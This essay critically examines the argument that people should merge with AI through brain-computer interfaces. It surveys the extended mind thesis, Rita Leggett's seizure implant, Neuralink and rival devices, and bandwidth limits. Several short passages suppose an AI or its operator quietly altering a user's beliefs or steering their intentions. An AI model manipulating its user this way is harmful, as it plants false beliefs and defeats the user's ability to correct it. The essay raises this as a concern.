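A device isn't part of a person's mind merely because it is implanted. Clark and Chalmers wrote that, for belief, there is "nothing sacred about skull and skin". If that means Otto's notebook can be part of his mind although it is outside his head, it also means that being inside the head isn't enough. A bullet fragment lodged in the brain, for example, isn't part of the mind. In Neuralink's prototype, moreover, only the electrodes and their electronics are in the body. Grok, the AI they connect to, is far too large to run on the implant.

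Some specialists in neurorights, meaning legal and moral protections for the mind, take a more favorable view of implants. In *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies*, Tesink and colleagues call permanent brain implants prime candidates for being part of the mind because they are close to the brain, can interact with it continuously and can play a large role in how a person thinks and feels. The last two reasons concern what the device does, and both could also apply to a device outside the body. Closeness to the brain may make both more likely, but it is not a substitute for either.

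### Trusting something with aims of its own

Otto's notebook has no aims, and only Otto writes in it. An AI agent, by contrast, decides for itself how to carry out a task, and the company that runs it can change it remotely.

Suppose that a company supplied Otto's notebook and changed the museum's address in it from 53rd Street to 51st, because a gallery on 51st had paid for visitors. Otto would confidently walk to 51st Street. If the notebook is part of his mind, the company would seem to have given him a false belief without his noticing. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe entries that someone had tampered with, but left the question open.

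Requiring Otto to have accepted each entry in the past would solve the problem, since he never accepted the new address. But it would also exclude nearly everything an AI tells its users, because most of it is new to them. Without the requirement, an AI can qualify whatever its aims are, as long as the person trusts it, and people can trust something that is misleading them.

Otto's notebook preserves what he has already decided or learned. Generative AI can also become involved earlier, while a person is still forming an intention. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) describes this with examples from drawing and writing. A writer who accepts an AI's suggestion for the second half of a sentence may never find out how they would have finished it, and may sincerely regard the result as what they meant to say.

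The philosopher Guido Cassinadri accepts that a device can be part of someone's mind and manipulate them at the same time. *The Right to Mental Integrity* (Cassinadri, 2025) updates Otto to "Cloud-Otto", who keeps his beliefs and plans on a smartphone connected to an online store of his data. Someone who altered that data could plant or remove a belief without engaging Cloud-Otto's reasoning. Cassinadri therefore proposes two layers of legal protection, which would first protect the biological person from the device and then protect the device from outside interference. That ranking would make little sense if a device that became part of a person's mind always served that person's interests.

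Clark and Chalmers allow that one person could be part of another's mind. In their example, the basketball coach John Wooden rarely remembered names, so his wife, Nell, who had a good memory for them, recognized people for him. Nell may have met every condition that Otto's notebook does, but she was also a separate person who could have misled her husband. The identity version of the merger argument assumes that once AI is part of a person, no separate party is left to turn against them. The extended mind thesis doesn't support that assumption, since by its standards a part of someone's mind can have its own intentions.

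### Rita Leggett's implant

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, had an experience much like the one advocates of merging hope for. Christine Kenneally told her story in the New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* In November 2010, when Leggett was 49, a surgeon in Melbourne laid sixteen electrodes on the surface of her brain. Wires under the skin connected them to a unit in her chest, which sent the recordings to a device she carried. Researchers recorded about half a dozen of her seizures and tuned an algorithm to her brain's patterns.

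The red warning light first came on while she was at the hairdresser, and she had time to get home and into bed before the seizure. From then on she took medication whenever she saw the light, and she stopped having seizures. She told Kenneally that she and the device "became one".

The device's maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money in 2013. Leggett's doctors let her keep the implant as long as they could, but there would have been no company to help if the battery ran out or a wire broke. She and her husband tried to buy it and offered to remortgage their house, according to an MIT Technology Review article excerpted on jmason.ie (2024), but surgeons removed it. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, interviewed her over six years and reported that she had felt more capable with the implant and suffered lasting trauma after losing it. When Kenneally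 visited six years after the removal, Leggett wept and said she missed her device.

Other people in the same trial felt very differently. Hannah Galvin, who was 22 when she joined, felt as if there were someone else inside her head. Her warning light flashed constantly because she was having as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day without knowing it. She became depressed and was enormously relieved when surgeons took the implant out. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the fifteen patients. Four felt more confident or more in control, and one felt a loss of control. The sixth mostly ignored the warnings and did not consider the technology an integral part of themselves.

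So people with the same kind of implant, in the same place, disagreed completely about whether it was part of them. Cassinadri concludes from two of these patients that a device can extend someone's mind without becoming part of their self. In his account, it becomes part of the self only if the person experiences it as their own and can judge whether it serves their goals and values. Leggett had accepted that she was epileptic and trusted the warnings, while the other patient had tried to ignore her epilepsy and the device kept reminding her of it.

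It is harder to say whether the implant was part of Leggett's mind. Cassinadri and Ienca (2024) argue in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation* that one can reasonably describe it either as part of her mind or as an external support for it. Losing it harmed her seriously under either description.

Leggett's story is good evidence that a person can feel united with a machine, but weaker evidence for the rest of the merger argument. Her implant had only read access, and she saw its warnings as a colored light, so the feeling of becoming one required neither write access nor much bandwidth. The device also had no aims that could have conflicted with hers. It only predicted seizures, and she decided what to do about them.

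### Four meanings of "part of me"

When people say a device is part of them, they may mean that it functions as part of them, that it feels like part of them, that they own it or that they control it. Leggett's device functioned as part of her and felt like part of her, but she didn't own it.

Clark and Chalmers explain the functional sense, in which a device is part of a person if it does a job in their thinking that a part of the brain might otherwise do. But this doesn't settle whether the person or the device is in charge. *Situating Machine Intelligence Within the Cognitive Ecology of the Internet* discusses the reverse possibility, in which people are components of a machine's thinking. If a person and an AI form one system, it may be just as accurate to call the person an extension of the AI.

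Leggett described a feeling. *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) discusses interviews with nine BCI users, one of whom began to say "I moved my arm" about a robotic arm. When such devices made errors, users tended to blame themselves. That may be a sign of skill, since people also blame themselves when they trip. But Zhao and Lin cite other research suggesting that BCI users can have an illusion of control. Someone who felt at one with an AI agent might likewise mistake its choices for their own, and so be less likely to correct it. Not every BCI user feels at one with the device. One user, Mr. O'Keefe, told The Economist (*What does a brain-computer interface feel like?*) that he was "just a bloke" and didn't feel enhanced.

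Ownership matters because an owner is harder to separate from a device, as Leggett found when she couldn't buy hers. But ownership isn't enough to make a device part of a person. Someone can own every piece of an implant while a company decides what software runs on it, and a thing can harm the person who owns it.

Control means that the device does what the person wants, and that the person can stop or correct it when it doesn't. People can lack this control even over parts of their own bodies. In a rare condition called alien hand syndrome, a patient's hand grasps objects or undoes buttons without the patient meaning it to. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* describes a related problem for designers of implants that turn brain activity into speech. The system has to distinguish words that a user wants to say aloud from words that the user is only thinking.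 If it fails, it may speak for the user against their wishes.

The merger argument requires that the person control the AI. An AI could do much of a person's thinking, feel like part of them and legally belong to them, and still pursue something they don't want.

The extended mind thesis doesn't imply that an AI closely connected to a person would share that person's aims. An AI that adapted to one person's brain for years could come to share them, and advocates might hope that closeness would bring control in this way. This can't be ruled out by definition, but Leggett's algorithm adapted closely to her brain and learned to predict seizures, the task that researchers had given it. An AI that reliably did what its user wanted, and that the user could correct, would already be aligned with that user, whether or not it was part of them.

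## What brain-computer interfaces can do

Premise 2 also includes a technical prediction, that devices will link people to AI more and more closely. Brain implants have improved a great deal since Rita Leggett received hers in 2010. But nearly all of the progress has been in reading from the brain, and the best devices mainly read its instructions to muscles.

### From neurons to words

Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses, and an electrode very close to a neuron can pick them up. Neuralink's current implant, the N1, has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads thinner than a human hair, according to Expansión's *Neuralink obtiene el aval de la FDA y avanza hacia la comercialización* (2026). Many neurons in the motor cortex fire faster or slower together, in a pattern that differs from one intended movement to another, and no single neuron stands for "left" or "hello".

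A program called a decoder learns these patterns from examples. Researchers ask the user to attempt a known movement, record the neurons' activity, and repeat this until the decoder can recognize the movement from the recording alone. Bradford Smith, the first person with ALS to receive a Neuralink implant, practiced with imagined movements of his hand and jaw. In t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt*, Smith says the cursor behaved like a drunk mouse at first, but controlling it suddenly became easy after weeks of training.

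Speech decoders apply the same method to the parts of the brain that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords. Kenneth Shock, who has ALS, received his implant in January 2026 as part of Neuralink's speech trial. He trained the decoder by first saying sentences aloud, then mouthing them silently, and finally imagining saying them without moving, according to Τα Νέα's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026). The decoder turns brain activity into phonemes, the sounds that make up words, and then into words.

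Decoders often mistake one phoneme for another, so a language model helps to work out what the person was probably trying to say. Card, Wairagkar and colleagues built such a system for Casey Harrell, a man with ALS who has 256 electrodes in his brain, and describe it in *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*. Their software generated the 100 most likely sentences, according to *A Lost Voice Regained*. The researchers then ranked these using probabilities from three models, including a large language model. Another program read the top-ranked sentence aloud in a voice modeled on recordings of Harrell from before his illness.

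In Harrell's system, the language model could only choose among sentences that already fitted the signals from his brain. Smith gave AI more control over his words. Grok suggested things for him to say in conversation and drafted some of his posts on X, so part of the wording was Grok's. Eran Klein, a neurologist who studies the ethics of implants, told t3n that speed trades off against accuracy. A user can communicate much faster by letting AI fill in more of the message, but less of the message then comes from the user's brain.

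Decoders also become less accurate over time because electrodes shift slightly and the brain's activity changes. Neuralink's users once spent about 55 minutes a week recalibrating theirs, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026). The company then trained new software on 50,000 hours of largely unlabeled brain recordings, much as AI companies train models on huge collections of text. Some users now need about 10 minutes a week. In one experiment, a decoder still worked about 20 months after its last calibration.

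#### What Grok receives

In the last step, a computer acts on the decoded words. It might display them, speak them or, in Neuralink's prototype, pass them to the AI agent Grok. The engineers who tested the prototype also wrote software that detects when the user is trying to speak, so he no longer has to press a button to start and stop. They also connected the system to iPhone calls, so the person at the other end hears the synthetic voice directly, as El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) describes.

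Neuralink's pairing of its brain implant with Grok is the closest thing yet to an AI connected to a human brain, and it could make someone who can neither move nor speak much more independent. But nothing Neuralink has described gives Grok access to the user's brain beyond the decoded request. Grok receives that request as a sentence and the user sees the result on a screen, much as people who can talk already use the assistant on their phone.

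Willett (2025), who works on speech decoders at Stanford, told the German Ethics Council that decoding inner speech, the words people say only in their heads, might make communication faster and more comfortable. He also expected future devices to record from areas outside the motor cortex and to work with higher-level representations of language. He thought engineers could solve the problem of keeping users in control of what such a device says aloud.

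### How fast the link is

The first speech decoder for a person with paralysis, in 2021, had a vocabulary of 50 words, according to Scientific American's *Brain-to-Speech Tech Good Enough for Everyday Use Debuts* (2024). Two years later, a Stanford team gave a woman with ALS a decoder with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and vocabulary was no longer the main limitation. Wu Tsai Neuro's *Brain chip helps voiceless patient communicate at 62 words per minute* describes her as approaching the pace of conversation, but the system got about one word in four wrong.

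| System | Vocabulary | Words per minute | Words wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, 2023 | 125,000 | 62 | About 25% |
| UC Davis (Casey Harrell), 2024 | 125,000 | 31.6 | 2.5% |
| Neuralink, one participant in the first week, 2026 | 125,000 | 75 | 5.8% |

*«Телепатия»* (2026) reports that Neuralink, which published its result on October 28, 2026, compared the speed to ordinary conversation. English speakers usually talk at around 150 words a minute. This participant was about half as fast, with roughly four wrong words a minute, which is still remarkable for someone with ALS after a week.

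The three systems served different people, so the table doesn't show which design is best. It suggests that performance depends on more than the number of electrodes, since Harrell's system made fewer errors with a quarter as many electrodes as the N1 has. Harrell's system also learned quickly. Yehya, writing for UC Davis, reports that it reached 99.6% accuracy on a 50-word vocabulary after 30 minutes of training, and 90.2% on the full vocabulary after another 1.4 hours.

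Harrell's later experience may be the most impressive result in the field. He has used his implant every day for two years with no researchers present, and he works full time (Constantin, 2026, *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*). Many earlier BCIs worked well only in a laboratory with a technician nearby.

Researchers measure cursor control in bits per second, which reflects how quickly and accurately a person selects targets. Someone who correctly picked one of 1,024 equally likely squares every second would reach 10 bits per second. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a digest of the company's publications, says able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse. Neuralink's record, set in 2026 by a participant known as P15, is 11.32. Chip.pl cautions that laboratories use different tasks and formulas, so such records are hard to compare.

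The best implant users have caught up with mouse users, at least at pointing. Neuralink is now trying software that guesses which object on the screen the user wants and jumps straight to it, instead of decoding each small movement of the cursor.

Paradromics, which makes a rival implant, claims much higher speeds. On its page *Clinical Study*, the company reports more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, compared with about 40 bits per second for transcribed human speech. But those tests took place before the implant's human trials and measured how much information the hardware could collect. A person may not be able to produce deliberate messages at anything like that rate.

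### Other ways to read the signals

Threads in the cortex give the clearest signals because they sit right beside the neurons. But implanting them requires brain surgery, and it is hard to keep electronics working in living tissue. Several of Noland Arbaugh's threads slipped out of his brain within weeks of his operation in 2024, and he lost control of the cursor until Neuralink changed its software. Tesla Mag reports that after Neuralink made further changes, signals improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. Neuralink says it has recorded no serious adverse effects from the device.

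| Method | What it picks up | What it takes to fit | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes in the cortex | Pulses from nearby neurons | Opening the skull | Speech at 75 words a minute |
| Electrodes in a blood vessel | Combined activity of many neurons | A catheter through a vein in the neck | Email, browsing and shopping |
| Ultrasound | Changes in blood flow | Sometimes a window in the skull | Laboratory experiments |
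| Wristband | Nerve signals arriving at muscles | Putting it on | Handwriting at 20.9 words a minute |

The American company Synchron implants its device, the Stentrode, without opening the skull. The Stentrode is a mesh tube much like the stents that hold arteries open. Doctors insert it through the jugular vein and guide it to a blood vessel over the motor cortex, as Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026) explains. The first ten users could send messages, shop online and operate an iPad.

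Electrodes that record through the wall of a blood vessel can detect when a group of neurons is active, but distinguishing individual neurons is much harder. Paradromics says its implant is 100 to 200 times faster than Synchron's reported performance, which would put Synchron's Stentrode at only 1 or 2 bits per second. Paradromics is a competitor, but Synchron also seems to want a more capable device. It is working on one that will go "beyond blood vessels", and its chief executive, Tom Oxley, has spoken of reaching several brain regions at once.

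Ultrasound can image the extra blood that flows to busy neurons. It can cover much more of the brain than a few dozen threads, but blood flow changes a second or more after the neurons fire, and the skull weakens and distorts the sound. Focused ultrasound can also alter brain activity, so ultrasound is a candidate for both reading and writing. Merge Labs, the company Altman co-founded, said at its launch in January 2026 that it would connect to neurons with molecules instead of electrodes and carry information using methods that include ultrasound. If this worked, it might matter more for merging than any current implant, because far more healthy people would consider a device without wires in the brain.

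A wristband can detect a movement command without touching the brain. When someone decides to move a finger, a signal travels down the arm and makes muscle fibers fire, which sensors on the skin can detect even if the finger barely moves. In 2025, Patrick Kaifosh, Thomas Reardon and colleagues at Meta described such a wristband in *A generic non-invasive neuromotor interface for human-computer interaction*, published in *Nature*. They trained its decoder on data from thousands of people so that it worked for new users without calibration. Users wrote at 20.9 words a minute by moving their fingers as if holding a pen, and adapting the decoder to each person improved this. Meta already sells a wristband of this kind with one model of its smart glasses.

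For most healthy people, the wristband weakens the case for an implant in the motor cortex. The implant reads a command just before it leaves the brain, and the wristband reads roughly the same command just after. An implant is vital for people whose nerves no longer carry the command, but anyone else would undergo brain surgery and save only a fraction of a second. To offer healthy users much more, an implant would have to read something that never reaches the muscles.

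### Why writing is harder than reading

Devices have long been able to send crude signals into the brain. Surgeons have implanted deep brain stimulators in well over 100,000 people. These stimulators can calm the tremor of Parkinson's disease by sending regular pulses into a small region of the brain, but the pulses carry hardly any information.

A visual prosthesis has to convey much more. A camera films the scene, a computer converts the image into a pattern of electrical pulses, and electrodes deliver the pulses to the visual cortex. In 1968 the British researchers Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin reported placing 80 electrodes over a blind woman's visual cortex. When they stimulated her brain through one of them, she saw a spot of light, called a phosphene.

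When researchers try to make a picture out of phosphenes by stimulating several places together, people often see blobs or scattered spots instead of a shape. Michael Beauchamp and colleagues had more success in 2020, when they stimulated electrodes one after another, as if tracing a letter on someone's palm. Blind participants could recognize the letters. But the method only traces single shapes, and is still far from letting people read a page or recognize a friend.

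Reading from the brain is easier than stimulating it, partly because reading can work with incomplete data. A few hundred neurons can be enough to guess an intended movement, just as a poll of a thousand voters can predict an election, and a language model can correct many of the mistakes. When researchers stimulate the brain, the current spreads to many neurons with different jobs and makes them fire together in a way they never normally would. Too much current can damage tissue or cause a seizure.

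Examples are also harder to collect for producing experiences than for decoding speech. To train a speech decoder, researchers show the user a sentence and record the brain activity that goes with it. To learn how to produce an experience, they have to stimulate the brain with one pattern at a time and ask what the person noticed.

In September 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Neuralink's visual prosthesis, Blindsight, a "breakthrough device" designation, which is meant to speed up review. According to Neurotech Reports, Blindsight uses a new chip with 1,680 stimulation channels. Even if each channel produced a separate dot, the picture would be only about 41 dots wide and 41 high. As of early December 2026, Neuralink had not listed any implantation of Blindsight in a person among the updates on its website.

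Sight is one of the more favorable cases for putting information into the brain. Neuroscientists know that neighboring points in a scene activate neighboring points in the visual cortex, so they know roughly where to stimulate. They have no such map for facts, and nobody knows which neurons to stimulate, or in what order, to make a person know the capital of Peru.

This is a serious problem for Naam and Urban's path toward merging. Even its first step, text in the mind's eye, would require a visual prosthesis far better than any that exists, and nobody has a rough method for the later steps. AI can already send its answers through the eyes and ears, which work very well and need no surgery. Musk's argument has always emphasized output more than input, so he could accept a link that runs mostly from brain to computer. But if people could learn what an AI was thinking only by reading a screen,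 it would be strange to call it part of their minds because it could read their commands.

### Who has an implant in late 2026

Neuralink announced on November 25, 2026, that it had implanted its device in more than 30 people. Many older reports give lower figures. The company had three participants in February 2025, seven when Neurotech Reports counted later that year, and 21 in January 2026. At least seven are in its British trial, according to NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. Every participant whose case Neuralink has publicized has a serious disability, usually paralysis from ALS or a spinal injury.

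Neuralink attracts the most money and attention, but other companies also have users. Neurotech Reports wrote in 2025 that Neuralink was far behind Blackrock Neurotech, an older company whose electrode arrays many academic researchers use. In China, 32 people had received an implant called NEO by March 2026, according to Qubit's *Kína engedélyezte a világ első, bénulás kezelésére alkalmas agyi implantátum klinikai használatát* (2026). Even including other trials, probably a few hundred people at most control a computer through a brain implant.

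China's regulator approved NEO for clinical use that month, the first approval anywhere for an implant of this type. The device has eight electrodes. It detects when a paralyzed person imagines moving a hand and then closes a soft robotic glove around an object. With the glove, all 32 recipients could grasp things they couldn't grasp before. The first brain implant for paralysis to reach ordinary patients was therefore one of the simplest, and the device's speed had little to do with its approval.

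Neuralink received the FDA's permission in November 2026 to begin LINK, its first pivotal trial. Earlier trials tested whether the implant was feasible, while a pivotal trial collects the evidence a company needs to apply to sell a device. People with ALS may be eligible. According to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*, the company didn't announce how many people would take part or how long the trial would last, and the implant remains unapproved. Even a complete success wouldn't settle whether healthy people should have the implant, because a risk of infection or bleeding that is worth taking to regain one's voice may not be worth taking to save time on email.

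Synchron began testing a second, fully wireless version of its Stentrode implant in the spring of 2026, then stopped enrolling volunteers because the device wasn't working properly. According to Infobae's summary of a Wired report, the company said that the fault was in the cable between the implant and its electronics, that it had found no safety problem, and that the pause was its own decision. It was also cutting jobs. Synchron had these problems despite raising $200 million the previous autumn.

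### How earlier forecasts have turned out

In 2017 Musk told Urban that people with no disability would be able to use a Neuralink device in about eight to ten years, or between about 2025 and 2027. He added that this depended heavily on regulators and on how well the devices worked for people with disabilities. With a year left in that range, Neuralink is only starting the trial that might let it sell an implant to people with ALS.

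Musk has often missed his shorter-term forecasts as well. Reuters counted at least four times since 2019 that he had predicted human trials were about to begin, in a story carried by Virgin Radio Dubai. Former and current employees told Reuters that Neuralink didn't apply to the FDA until early 2022, and that the agency rejected the application over several safety concerns, including the implant's lithium battery. The FDA gave permission for human trials in May 2023, and Arbaugh received his implant eight months later.

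On the last day of 2025, Musk wrote that Neuralink would begin high-volume production in 2026 and move to almost entirely automated surgery. He also said that its threads would pass through the dura, the tough membrane around the brain, so surgeons would no longer need to remove it. He called this change a "big deal", according to Becker's Hospital Review. Neuralink first performed an operation with threads passing through the dura in June.

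Neuralink's participant counts do not clearly show high-volume production. The total rose from three to 21 in roughly the year before January 2026, and then to "30+" over the next ten months. Unless "30+" means many more than 30, the company implanted devices more slowly in 2026 than in 2025. It may have been waiting for the pivotal trial.

Of Musk's forecasts, those about speed matter most to his argument. In 2024 he told Fridman that the link might reach a megabit (a million bits) per second in five years. That is about 88,000 times the cursor record of 11.32 bits per second. To get there by the summer of 2029, Neuralink would need to double its speed roughly every two months. Speech probably carries more information than a cursor does, but a participant speaking at ordinary conversational speed would still send only about 40 bits per second.

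His newest forecast, from October 30, 2026, is less exact, saying only that output will "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". Exceeding typing speed seems quite possible, since 75 words a minute is already faster than most people type. Nobody has yet shown that a person can, by any method, deliberately produce language several times faster than speech.

#### How many neurons researchers can record

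Past progress in recording neurons also gives reasons for caution. In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected published experiments going back to the 1950s and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years. At that rate, going from a thousand neurons to a million would take about 70 years. Computer chips improved more than three times as fast over much of the same period. Urban discussed this trend in 2017 and thought, as Musk's team did, that the field would have to progress faster than it had.

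In 2021, Jeffrey Demas, Alipasha Vaziri and colleagues used a microscope to record the activity of about a million neurons in a mouse. Their method requires neurons genetically altered to glow when active, and it measured each neuron only about twice a second, which is too slow to follow individual pulses.

Human implants have advanced less. In July 2021, Neuralink published a design for a chip that could record from and stimulate 1,024 electrodes, and the N1 has the same number today. Most of the recent gains seem to have come from better software and more reliable placement of the electrode threads. More electrodes might still help. Neuralink researchers reported in January 2026 that the estimated number of independent activity patterns in the motor cortex keeps rising as more neurons are recorded. This may mean that current implants miss a lot, or that the estimates are unreliable.

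The best reason to expect faster progress is that AI can help with much of the work. Language models already correct decoded speech, and Neuralink's training on 50,000 hours of recordings borrows from the way companies build chatbots. Very capable AI might also design better electrodes, or work out how brain activity corresponds to knowledge, which would be necessary for writing knowledge into the brain. Progress could then be faster than the past trend, as advocates of merging hope. But in that case the advanced AI would have to come before the merger, which is the order Musk warned against.

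## Whether a faster link would let people keep up with AI

Premise 3 is that the joint being of person and AI will arrive in time and be able to compete with AI that stays separate. Musk expressed this hope at a Neuralink presentation, where he said that even benign AI would leave people behind, but that with a fast enough link to the brain "we can actually go along for the ride" (Verdict). In 2017 he had told an audience in Dubai that merging was "mostly about bandwidth", particularly for the brain's output to the computer (Fortune, 2017).

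### What bits per second measure

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Each additional bit doubles the number of possibilities, so a person who sends ten bits per second chooses among about a thousand possible messages every second.

Text carries less information than its length suggests, because readers can predict much of it. Anyone who has read "Happy birth" learns almost nothing from the next three letters. In 1951, the information theorist Claude Shannon estimated that English carries only about one bit per character for a reader who predicts it as well as possible.

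Neuralink's speech implant reached 75 words a minute. At six characters a word, including the space, and about one bit per character, that is roughly 7.5 bits per second. Ordinary conversation at 150 words a minute comes to about 15. A well-known study of 17 languages put speech at 39 bits per second, two to three times as high, mainly because it predicted each syllable only from the one before it. Listeners who follow the whole sentence can predict much better, so each syllable gives them less new information.

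That matters little next to the AI in Musk's comparison, which communicates at a terabit (a trillion bits) per second. The table multiplies the implant's 7.5 bits per second by 100, and then by the factors of 1,000 and 1 million that Musk has suggested.

| Gain | Bits per second | Equivalent in text | Terabit AI is still faster by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5 | 75 words a minute | 130 billion times |
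| Hundredfold | 750 | A short novel in ten minutes | 1.3 billion times |
| Thousandfold | 7,500 | A short novel every minute | 130 million times |
| Millionfold | 7.5 million | A million short novels in 1,000 minutes | 130,000 times |

The comparison is a little unfair to people, since a terabit per second describes how fast computers can move data, and most data isn't a message to anyone. Suppose an AI writes a hundred words a second. Measured the same way as the implant, that is 600 bits per second, or 80 times the implant's rate. A hundredfold gain would let the implant user overtake one copy of this AI, but not the combined output of a company running ten thousand copies.

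Musk's estimate that people average less than one bit per second covers the whole day, including the time they spend not talking. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody communicates that many tokens (pieces of text about the length of a short word) in a day. A token usually carries more than one bit, but his estimate is still roughly right, because someone who speaks 15,000 words a day sends about 90,000 bits, or roughly one per second. The same person can send about 15 bits per second while talking. Their average is low because they spend most of the day not talking, and a faster link wouldn't help when they have nothing to say.

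### Whether the link or the brain sets the pace

People may not have much more to send through a faster link, even when they try. Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human thought and action run at about 10 bits per second across very different tasks. If they are right, the brain limits the rate more than the link does.

Zheng and Meister begin with a fast typist, who types 120 words a minute. At five characters a word and one bit a character, that is 10 bits per second. Meister told The Transmitter this means the typist could produce any one of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second.

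The typist's fingers might be the bottleneck, so Zheng and Meister looked for tasks that separate thinking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, then solves it from memory. A cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> arrangements, so identifying one requires about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second, and needed only slightly longer to make the moves. If hands were the main obstacle, studying the cube should have taken far less time than turning it.

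Memory contests and video games give similar results. A world champion memorized the order of a shuffled deck of cards in 12.74 seconds, or about 18 bits per second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft reach about 10, despite their very fast fingers, because they have fewer keys to choose from than a typist does. Reading is faster, at 28 to 45 bits per second, so the figure of 10 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate.

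Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cells in one eye can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. The brain handles these signals in parallel, but for unknown reasons people seem to pursue only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another.

Zheng and Meister call the belief that people think much faster than they can speak "the Musk illusion". They think it arises because a person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, which feels like having all of them at once. They predict that an implant would let Musk's brain communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, so he could just as well use a telephone. Neuralink's cursor record of 11.32 bits per second fits the prediction but doesn't rule out much faster rates. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific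 American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit.

#### Objections to the estimate

The neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski object that the estimate leaves out the unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) summarizes their view that this control occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Matt Angle, who heads the implant maker Paradromics, writes in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints, ten positions for each and ten updates a second.

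This is a good reason to build fast implants for people who want to move a robotic arm as naturally as their own. Fast implants would help much less with AI, because people judge an AI's plan by conscious thought rather than by the reflexes they use for balance. Sauerbrei himself told The New York Times (2024) that the argument about conscious tasks was "pretty airtight".

Angle also points out that a device may need to record data quickly even when the thoughts it is decoding are slow. A traffic camera needs a sharp image to read a license plate, even though the plate number is only a few characters. So companies have good reasons to add electrodes even if Zheng and Meister are right, but the extra data would mostly improve accuracy.

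All of these measurements come from people using their ordinary bodies, so they don't rule out a faster stream of ideas inside the mind. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) treats the speed of that stream as an open question. Jiang expects real gains at first, as implants bypass damaged nerves and make fewer errors. After that, speed would increasingly depend on how quickly people form and confirm their intentions. An implant might detect a word that someone considered and rejected, or irritation that they would rather keep to themselves. Sending all of this to an AI would transmit more bits, but if the person has to approve each item before it counts as theirs, the link can be no faster than their approval.

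Another objection is that counting bits understates how much meaning people convey. "The usual, please" carries very little information, but a barista who knows the customer can make the right drink. Musk told Fridman that memes work similarly, because the listener already has most of the idea. He also said that having to compress thoughts into a few words may help people work out what matters most, and that a higher data rate would probably make them far more verbose.

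I find no way to square this with his comparison between a person and a tree.

Unlike a plant, a person has language and can write "don't sell the house," which any competent AI will understand. The better an AI understands someone, the fewer bits they need to send to direct it, so improving that understanding can partly replace a faster link.

More information could flow from AI to people than from people to AI. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for human work with AI agents, estimates that people can tell an agent at most about 20 bits per second, roughly the speed of speech. It puts the limit on what an agent can show people much higher, because a good diagram conveys at a glance what would take pages of prose. Using that extra capacity would require better diagrams, which people can view without an implant.

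### A fixed gain against growing AI

If the brain is not the limit, a faster link could make people twice as good at supervising AI. The pseudonymous writer niplav objects in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* that this advantage would vanish as soon as AI became twice as fast or twice as capable.

A *g*-fold gain lasts for log<sub>2</sub>(*g*) doublings of AI's ability. If AI's ability doubled every year, a hundredfold gain would last less than seven years, and a millionfold gain about 20. If it doubled every six months, both gains would last half as long.

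This assumes that an AI twice as capable is also twice as hard to supervise, which may be too pessimistic because checking work is often easier than doing it. For example, a computer can check a mathematical proof that no person could have found. Even a seven-year advantage could be valuable if researchers used it to solve alignment.

niplav's other objection is harder to answer. Someone at a keyboard can already rate an AI's plans, inspect its workings and correct it, and a BCI would let them do the same things faster. If nobody knows which corrections would make a very capable AI safe, sending them faster doesn't help much.

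When Urban raised the problem of speed, Musk replied that more bandwidth is "directionally correct". He told Fridman in 2024 that a higher output rate would be "better than the current situation". This is a fair reply if the aim is to tell AI more about what people want, since any improvement then helps, however far behind people remain. It is a poor reply if the aim is to compete, as it is in Premise 3, because people could narrow the gap and still be too slow.

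### Whether people with AI outperform AI alone

A person merged with an AI can compete with AI alone only if the person adds something the AI lacks, or at least doesn't hold it back. Researchers can test this without implants by studying teams of people and AI, and chess players tested it this way long ago.

The world champion Garry Kasparov lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in the first major event of "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a computer. In 2005 two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. They used three ordinary computers and beat grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a good way of working with it could beat a strong computer.

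No single match marks the end of their advantage, but by the late 2010s chess programs were so strong that a person who overruled one was much more likely to spoil a good move than to correct a bad one. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and take days over each move, almost every top-level game now ends in a draw. People therefore remained useful partners for perhaps 10 to 20 years after a machine first beat the world champion.

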